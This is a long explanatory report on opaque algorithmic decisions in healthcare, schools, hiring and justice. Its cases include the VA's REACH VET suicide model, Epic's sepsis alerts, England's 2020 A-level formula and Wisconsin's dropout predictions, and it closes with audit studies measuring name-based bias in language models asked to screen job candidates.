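# Black-box algorithmic decisions in medicine, education, hiring and justice: why they are hard to explain and who answers for them

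## What a black-box decision is

A black-box decision is a decision about a person that relies on a computer system's output when some or all of the people concerned cannot follow how the system got that output from the facts. Hospitals use such systems to pick out patients for extra care, schools to grade or flag students, employers to sort applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Each system uses a *model*, a mathematical function fitted to past data that turns facts about a case into a score, a label or a text. An *input feature* is a fact that goes into the model, such as an age, a lab value or a word in a résumé. The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer* is the hospital, school, employer or court that uses it. The *decision subject* is the patient, student, applicant or defendant the decision is about.

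### From past records to a decision

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health system for about nine million veterans. Since April 2017 it has used a model called REACH VET to find the patients at highest risk of suicide. Officials, researchers and reporters have together documented most of the steps, which is rare.

The VA wanted to know which patients needed more help. Health records don't contain that information, so the developers had to choose a recorded outcome for the model to predict, and no calculation can settle which outcome is right. They chose death by suicide within the next 30 days. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, refitted the model to predict either a suicide attempt or a death by suicide. They did so partly because models can be fitted better with more events,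 and about 2,700 VA patients a month attempt suicide or die by it, while deaths alone number roughly 200. Their other reason was ethical, since an attempt does lasting harm even when the person survives.

The same choice of outcome arises in hiring, where it can determine whether a model disadvantages a protected group, according to *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). Often, some of the possible outcomes have been recorded well and others badly. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a slide presentation from the VA's suicide prevention office, McCarthy notes that reports from local sites identify only about one in three suicides among VA patients. A model fitted to those reports alone would count the rest as survivors.

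For the proof of concept, the team then took monthly records from 2009 to 2011. For each month, they kept every patient who died by suicide and 1% of those who survived the month. They set part of this sample aside to check the result and listed 381 candidate features.

Only at this point did arithmetic take over. The first REACH VET model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

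$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{61}x_{61})}}$$

Each *x* is one feature of a patient, such as the number of recent emergency visits, and each *b* is a weight. A fitting procedure, rather than anyone at the VA, set the weights by searching for values that gave high probabilities to patients who had died and low ones to patients who had not. It also applied a penalty for every weight, which reduced the weights of features that added little to zero and left 61 features. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard health-policy professor who did this work, told GovExec for *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that accuracy rises as variables are added, then levels off, and eventually falls. It falls because the formula starts to fit chance patterns in the old data.

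The VA now had a monthly score for each patient. Officials turned the scores into decisions by flagging the top 0.1%, which in 2021 meant about 6,800 people a month. Because the cutoff is a rank rather than a fixed level of risk, whether a patient is flagged depends partly on how everyone else scores. The cutoff also affects how many patients are flagged who would not die by suicide, and how many are missed who would. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, a companion paper to the retraining study, found that about five in every 10,000 flagged patients died by suicide, and that 98.1% of suicides occurred among patients who were not flagged. Moving the cutoff to the top 1% would flag more of the patients who die by suicide, but it would also send clinics ten times as many names.

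In the VA programme, people carry out the last step. A coordinator at each hospital opens a dashboard of flagged patients and passes each name to the right clinician, who reviews the patient's care, decides whether to change it and contacts the patient. In other settings this step is automatic, as when software rejects every application below a cut-off. Even when a clinician decides, the people at highest risk may not be those whom a given form of help would benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats this gap between score and action as a separate design problem. The VA's results are consistent with this concern. Meerwijk and colleagues cite an evaluation that linked the programme to a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt but found no effect on deaths.

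Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), call the two halves of this path the *trainer* and the *screener*. The screener is the finished formula that takes in a person's features and returns a prediction. The trainer is the process that produces the screener, including the choice of past cases, outcome and candidate features. Their example is a police department that wants to hire "good" officers. If the developers define good as making many arrests, the screener will favour applicants likely to make them; if they define it as rapport with the neighbourhood, it will favour others. The data, however, determine whether left-handedness counts, and the fitting will leave it out if left-handed officers performed no differently in the past. The researchers conclude that the trainer is in some sense the opposite of a black box, and that problems such as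 discrimination enter through the human choices.

That is a good guide to where responsibility lies, though the human and automatic parts are harder to separate than it suggests. In The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), reporters from the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project showed that the algorithm's 61 features included "divorced and male" and "widowed and male" but not military sexual trauma, which about one in three women veterans report when the VA screens them. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, replied that officials had considered sexual trauma but left it out because it was not among the most powerful predictors. The data may well have supported him, but officials chose to make predictive power the only criterion, and they could decide otherwise. Version 2.0 of the model includes sexual trauma and intimate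 partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, as Military.com reported in *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

Developers also choose what kind of function to fit, and the VA changed this too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes version 2.0, in use since June 2025, as drawing on 650 predictors and more than seven million veterans. This version uses ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of many models into one score. Knowing who chose the target and the data does little to help trace how the combined models produced one veteran's score.

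### Withheld, or too complex to follow

The term "black box" can mean a recording device, like the one in an aeroplane, or a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale argues that people live with both, because firms record them ever more closely using methods that the people being recorded cannot inspect.

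The second meaning covers two cases. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from a proprietary one, which its owner keeps secret. A system can be both. A court order or a change of policy can open a proprietary formula, but publishing a network of millions of weights does little to help readers understand it.

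A system can also be a black box to one person and not to another, so this report uses *opacity* for a relation between a system and a particular person. In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the decision subject cannot learn how a system reached its output but the institution could find out, and "standard" when the experts cannot find out either. The first REACH VET model was opaque only in the shallow way, because a statistician could read its 61 weights. By Miller's description of the phone call, a veteran hears something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk" and an offer of help. The VA told the Fuller Project's reporters that it would share its data on flagged patients only in response to a freedom-of-information request.

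An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) classify logistic regressions and decision trees as "glass-box" systems, and deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) as black boxes. They concede that the distinction is a matter of degree, since people can't follow a regression with thousands of variables either.

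Their typology also covers the large language models that many institutions now use. An outside company trains the model on a general task, such as predicting the next word, and a hospital or employer then adapts it with instructions in plain language. The institution did not choose the training data or the original target, and usually cannot inspect them.

### Three things "explain" can mean

Suppose a flagged patient asks the clinician on the phone why they were flagged. The clinician might say that two emergency visits and a new prescription pushed the score up. This explains what caused one output, and different entries in the record would have produced a different score. Or the clinician might describe how the system works in general, using two years of records and 61 features to rank patients each month. The patient could accept both answers and still ask for a justification, which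 would have to show why the hospital is right to sort people on these facts and with this cut-off.

None of the three answers gives the cause of the patient's risk. Rudin points out that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. When several features are correlated, the fitting process keeps whichever predict best, so a feature can have a large weight without causing the outcome.

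Müller argues that people who ask why an important decision was made want reasons, not just causes. Someone who learns only that a computer refused a credit card application knows what caused the refusal, but may worry that it rested on the wrong criteria, perhaps the applicant's birthplace. Müller traces this demand for reasons to the ordinary practice of explaining and justifying what we do, and adopts a definition by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, in which a process is opaque to a person who lacks access to, or cannot survey, all the steps of its justification. On this view, the people who used the machine, rather than the machine itself, must be able to explain the decisions they based on its output.

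The dispute over REACH VET supports Müller's view. The critics had the list of features and the VA's statement of why sexual trauma was not on it, so they already had a fairly good causal explanation. Allison Jaslow, who leads a veterans' association, objected that the VA could "rationalize overlooking women veterans at risk of suicide", and more detail about the weights would not have answered that objection.

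Some reply that demanding explanations from algorithms sets a double standard, because people explain their own decisions poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues call human cognition the ultimate black box. Müller accepts that the human record is unimpressive, but answers that we ask for a degree of justification, which rises with the stakes and is highest in places like courts. This seems right about what people are owed, but it leaves open whether the justification has to come from inside the model, and much of the disagreement over black boxes is about that question. A hospital, for example, might justify relying on a model by its record in trials, without anyone following its inner steps.

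### Who asks, and what they need

Different people put the question, and an answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did the hospital single me out, or pass me over? | The entries in the record that mattered, a chance to correct them, and the medical reason for acting on them |
| Student | Is this grade or flag about my work? | The evidence about this student in particular, and a teacher with the power to change the result |
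| Job applicant | Did they turn me down for something relevant to the job? | The criteria, their link to the work, and what would have changed the outcome |
| Defendant | How do I contest this score before the court decides? | The inputs, the method and its known error rates, in time to challenge them |
| Clinician | Does the score already count what I can see in front of me? | The list of features, and how far to trust the score for this kind of patient |
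| Auditor | Does the system work, and for whom does it fail? | Access to the model, the data and the outcomes, across many cases |
| Judge | What does this number measure, and what does it leave out? | The target, the omissions, and grounds that a written ruling can cite |

Rudin's discussion of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use for bail and parole, gives concrete examples of these needs. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A typing error may matter more to the defendant than the formula. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, over half of forms will contain at least one mistake.

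### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, and this report uses the word in that sense. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

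Two features of the definition matter for black boxes. First, Bovens argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Second, the actor must face possible consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity.

By this measure the VA has faced some accountability for REACH VET. Reporters questioned Miller in 2024 and published his answers, including his admission that he was not sure what the agency was doing to comply with presidential orders on AI and discrimination. In September 2025 members of Congress, which funds the programme, questioned VA officials about the revised model. A veteran who gets the phone call is in a weaker position, because the clinician can justify the decision to ring but the people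 who chose the target, the features and the cut-off are not on the call.

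## Algorithms in hospitals and schools

The VA built REACH VET for its own patients and has published a good deal about it. Many hospitals and schools know less about the models they use, because they buy them from companies that keep the formulas secret or receive scores from state agencies with little explanation.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell that a patient is developing it. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn doctors. Every 15 minutes, the model turns a patient's demographic details, laboratory results, medications and radiology data into a score from 0 to 100. When the score exceeds a set threshold, clinicians get an alert and decide whether to examine the patient and start treatment.

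Epic's formula was a penalised logistic regression, the same type as the first REACH VET model. A statistician could have understood it, but Epic kept it proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had properly tested it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. The alerts are meant for sepsis patients whom doctors have not treated promptly with antibiotics, and the model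 identified only 183 of them.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to what the model was trained to predict. Epic's developers had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict that clinicians would notice sepsis, at about the time they noticed it. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, though these often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that the company's analysis was correct under its own definition of sepsis, but thought the definition was wrong for patients and hospitals.

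Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It is designed to predict sepsis as defined clinically, and developers train it on local patients. People would find this version much harder to follow than the first, but it predicts better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84.

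Staff still face many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. The study did not test whether the alerts save lives. It also counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it would count a case that every clinician missed as no sepsis. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

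### Cost in place of illness

Many health systems use a commercial risk score to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra nursing support and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score, which affects millions of patients. The model uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but does not use race. At the hospital they examined, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for this extra care automatically, and doctors considered whether to offer it to others above the 55th percentile.

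The researchers compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The developers had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care as a *proxy*, or measurable substitute, for the patient's need for care. Sick people do cost more on average, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

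An explanation of how the model worked would probably not have exposed this fault. A doctor who asked why a patient scored low could truthfully have been told that the patient had few costly procedures and little past spending. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, and race was not among its inputs. The researchers found the fault because they knew the model's target was cost and had a separate measure of health to compare it with. When they worked with the developer on a new target that combined health with cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

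### Software that reads scans

Most medical AI products analyse images. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed about 1,250 AI-enabled devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. The list is a poor measure of hospital use, because it shows which devices companies may sell. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018, though AI users may have been more likely to reply. Researchers in Sweden have tested AI-supported mammography in a large randomised trial.

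These systems typically take in the pixels of a scan and return a probability, a mark on a suspicious area or a place in the reading queue. Most use deep neural networks, so neither the radiologist nor the developer can trace how the pixels led to the output. The radiologist can still look at the same scan and disagree, but a clinician has no equivalent way to check a prediction about what will happen to a patient next month.

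### How long care should last

Insurers also use predictions, and one prediction tool has led to a major lawsuit. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Some members need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The two sides in the lawsuit disagree about how the company's staff use this estimate.

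Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Potter, an insurance critic, recounts the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) and corrects a popular claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The complaint alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who appeal may have the strongest cases. Potter adds that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole lost more than 80% of appeals against refused requests in 2023. A high reversal rate is therefore weak evidence of what the algorithm contributed.

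Evidence about how managers used the estimate is more relevant to the case. The news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If that is right, staff had little room to use their own judgement, however accurate the model was. UnitedHealth denies the central charge. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that the tool helps families and providers plan care, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

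In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The order also covers the company's internal AI review board. It cites a Senate inquiry's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

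However, the court did not make UnitedHealth produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which it considered irrelevant to a contract dispute. The families could therefore win without anyone outside the company learning how the model calculated Lokken's number.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage, or whether the families may sue on behalf of all affected members. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over a late defence, which *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) asked the court to reject. The plaintiffs say members overpaid because their premiums were for review by people, and they want compensation. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

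### Scoring teachers in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with software from the company SAS. The software used test results to estimate how much better or worse each teacher's pupils had done than their past results suggested, and gave the teacher a "value-added" score. Administrators could use a low score as a ground for dismissal. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores or check that they were accurate.

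The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The US Constitution bars a public employer from taking away a protected job without due process, which includes a fair chance to contest the grounds. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Smith (2017) described a conflict between that right and the secrecy of commercial algorithms. He rejected most of the teachers' other arguments and did not find that the scores were wrong, but he let the due-process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The scores were also interdependent, so correcting one teacher's could change everyone else's.

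The district settled that October. According to the union's press release, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), it agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Courthouse News reported that Houston had already dropped SAS in 2016. The settlement still leaves room for a scoring system that teachers can check.

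### England's published formula

In England, secrecy was not the main problem. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including the A-levels that decide university places. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked each school to predict its pupils' grades and to rank the pupils in each subject. A formula then worked out what share of a school's entrants in a subject should get each grade:

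$$P_{kj} = (1-r_j)\,C_{kj} + r_j\,(C_{kj} + q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

Ofqual ran this calculation separately for each subject. *C* is the share of entrants at school *j* who got grade *k* in the subject over the previous three years. Ofqual used pupils' earlier exam results to predict that share for this year's group, *q*, and for the previous groups, *p*. *r* is the fraction of this year's group whose earlier results were available. The expression simplifies to *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*), which is the school's past record, adjusted up or down if this year's pupils looked stronger or weaker than their predecessors. Ofqual then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Teachers' predicted grades counted fully only in groups of five or fewer, and partly in groups of up to about 15.

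Suppose nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for three years, and this year's students had much the same earlier results as previous groups. Then *C* is zero, *q* equals *p*, and the best physics student in the school cannot get the top grade.

On 13 August about 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. Top grades rose more at private schools, which more often have small classes, than at state comprehensives. After four days of protest the government gave pupils the grade their school had predicted, or the calculated one if that was higher.

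Ofqual had published the method in a 319-page report on the day of the results, too late for outsiders to test it beforehand. The Royal Statistical Society had offered experts in the spring, but it objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign. Anyone could now work out where a grade came from, but this did not calm the pupils. The formula kept the national spread of grades fairly close to that of earlier years, as Ofqual had intended. Pupils still had no good reason why the results of older pupils at the same school should limit their own. In Müller's terms, they could learn the cause of their grade but lacked a justification for it.

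### Predicting who will drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored the state's middle-school pupils from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income, race and facts about the school. It gave each pupil an estimated chance of graduating on time and a colour-coded label of low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no firm guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. The model combined random forests with boosted trees, so a counsellor could not have traced how a pupil's record led to a label.

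Many staff did not know what data the algorithm used either. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) found that the state's guide for schools did not mention race, gender or free school lunches as inputs. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent recalled. Reporters obtained documents about the algorithm through a public-records request and found that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

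The Markup also reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. This is less bad than it sounds, because the system labelled pupils high risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Most pupils with a 70% chance will graduate, so even a perfect model using that cut-off would label many future graduates high risk. But a teacher who sees only a red label cannot know this, and pupils told the reporters that the label was stigmatising.

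*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked pupils reasonably well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk. But it scored White and non-White pupils differently even when they graduated at the same rate. At a graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk.

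The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below a cut-off, who were alike in nearly everything but the label. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk was associated with an increase of about five percentage points in on-time graduation. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the labels may have helped somewhat or not at all.

The researchers also found that the state may not have needed individual scores. A model that used only facts about schools and districts would have identified a group of pupils at least as suitable for help, because the school a child attended accounted for most of the predictable risk. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. In 2011 the education department had asked for $20 million to send to struggling districts. After the governor cut that money, the department turned to the prediction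 system, which would not have paid for tutors even if it had been better or easier to understand.

Wisconsin's education department (DPI) withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it considered other tools. Its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still listed them as unavailable in August 2026.

### Machine-marked essays

Several US states now use software to mark pupils' essays. In Texas, software scores every essay written in English, and people then check about a quarter of them, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*. In New Jersey, software alone was marking about 90% of essays on the main state tests before the state introduced its newest format, the newsletter ClassCloud reports.

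Massachusetts uses AI to score essays on its MCAS tests. The software awards points for the development of ideas and for standard English, up to seven in total in the lower grades. In 2025 it gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state blamed a "temporary technical issue", which does little to explain the errors.

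The fault came to light in July, during a period when districts can query results. An elementary school teacher in Lowell, who knew the pupils, read their essays and noticed that some of the scores did not fit. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked the essays and told Boston.com that one with a score of zero out of seven deserved a six. The state then found the other errors. The error rate was about 0.2%, so a spot check of a few hundred essays could easily have missed the fault.

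### How people found the faults

Investigators mostly found these faults by comparing a system's output with outside evidence. The Michigan team used later diagnoses, Obermeyer's team used medical records, Perdomo's team used graduation data, and the Lowell teacher used the essay. None of them needed to read the model's weights. In the sepsis and care-management cases, reading the weights might even have reassured people, because the main fault was in what the developers had trained the model to predict. But all except the teacher needed records on thousands of people, which no single patient or pupil has.

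Houston and England had no such record, because nobody can observe how a class would have done under another teacher, or what a pupil would have scored in an exam that never took place. People there had to redo the calculation or dispute the method to challenge a result, so they needed the formula far more than the sepsis researchers did.

These cases are also a biased sample, because all of them became public. Outsiders found many faults without inspecting the models, but faults that show up in outcomes are easier to discover than those that only an inspection would reveal. The number they found is therefore weak evidence of how many they missed.

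## Algorithms in hiring and criminal justice

A hospital can check a sepsis alert against what later happens to the patient. Employers and courts find it harder to check predictions because their decisions often prevent them from seeing the outcome. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a defendant in prison has little chance to commit the predicted offence. Investigators can instead change one detail of a résumé and run the software again, or follow the defendants who were released.

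### Amazon's résumé model

In 2014 Amazon began building software to pick out the best job applicants. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people who knew about it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms and gave each applicant from one to five stars. Recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires.

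Most of the old résumés came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software development and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, and more to verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

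The team could find individual terms like these and make the models treat them neutrally. But nobody could promise that the models wouldn't use the thousands of remaining terms to sort people by sex. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

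Amazon's own staff found the fault, and the public learned of it only because some of them talked to a reporter. A rejected applicant had no way to discover it. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that candidates might never know an employer had used such software.

### How current products grade applicants

Workday sells HiredScore, a product that compares a résumé with a job description and gives the applicant a letter grade. Workday's *Concept* (2023) defines an A as meeting or exceeding the basic requirements, a B as meeting them, a C as meeting some, and a D as not meeting them. Recruiters with many applications can sort them by grade or filter out everyone below a chosen grade. The software gives no grade to someone who sends no résumé or sends one in a format it can't read.

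Workday tells recruiters that a C or D candidate may still be a great fit, and also that candidates with top grades are the most likely to reach an interview. The second point is weaker evidence for the grades than it seems, because A candidates will get more interviews if recruiters read their applications first, even if the grades measure fit poorly.

In August 2026 Workday (2026) introduced a version that uses a large language model. The older version translates an employer's requirements into a fixed framework before matching them, while the new one checks each requirement separately against the résumé. The basic requirements determine whether the candidate gets one of the top two grades (A or B) or one of the bottom two (C or D), and the preferred requirements help determine which of the two. The recruiter sees which requirements the candidate met, a short explanation for each, and pointers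 to the relevant parts of the résumé. Employers keep the older version unless they ask for the new one.

A recruiter can use these explanations to catch some errors, such as a degree the software overlooked. They are less useful for finding bias, because one applicant's explanation can't show what grade the same résumé would have received under another name. Workday also faces a class action alleging that its screening tools discriminate.

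Other products still learn from an employer's past choices, as Amazon's models did. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025) describes software that automatically grades outside applicants when they apply. Employers can have it analyse old applications and job postings to build a pool of past candidates for comparison, according to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined*. The software hides grades for applicants who live in New York City because of the city's legal requirements.

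Eightfold, another vendor, removes names and other personal details from a résumé before its model scores the match from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared this model with nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The researchers all work for Eightfold. Eightfold's model had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best language models.

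They also calculated an impact ratio, which divides the selection rate of the least-selected group by that of the most-selected. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Eightfold's model scored 0.957 across racial groups, while the best language model scored 0.809 and the other eight fell below 0.8.

The researchers counted a candidate as successful if the employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them, so the AUC measures agreement with employers' past decisions. It would make Eightfold's model look better than it is if recruiters had seen the model's scores when they made those decisions. The impact ratio compares groups of different people, so a low ratio could reflect bias, real differences in qualifications, or both.

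### Language models as screeners

Researchers can separate those two explanations by giving a model the same résumé twice under different names. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending out fictitious applications and counting the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the method to 14 language models in June 2026 (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

Researchers took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model a posting and one candidate, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. This produced 24,024 pairs per model. A second comparison, of male and female names, used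 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Economists had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing so many models.

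The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten of the later models favoured women, and two had no clear gap.

The table shows six of the 14 models. A plus sign means the model favoured White or male names, and brackets mark gaps that could be due to chance. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, is the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

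| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) | 7.4% |

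Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models, and suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave well, overcorrected before stabilizing. That may be right, but they did not test it, and their sample has only one older-generation model. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that recent models mostly don't share GPT-3.5-turbo's bias and often have a smaller one in the other direction. Many of the 14 models are also small and cheap, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

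The last column matters more to an individual applicant than the average gap does. GPT-oss-120b had no clear racial gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in more than one in nine pairs. These differences nearly cancelled out, with only the White name getting a "yes" in 1,382 pairs and only the Black name in 1,421. Some of this may be noise, since a language model's answer to the same question can change between runs even at its most predictable setting. Either way, the employer would have no good reason to offer the rejected applicant for the decision.

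A larger experiment in November 2026 found a bias in favour of men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the candidate's past jobs, schooling and skills the same, but varied the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. For example, they might describe the candidate as a "technical lead" in the male version and a "people manager" in the female version.

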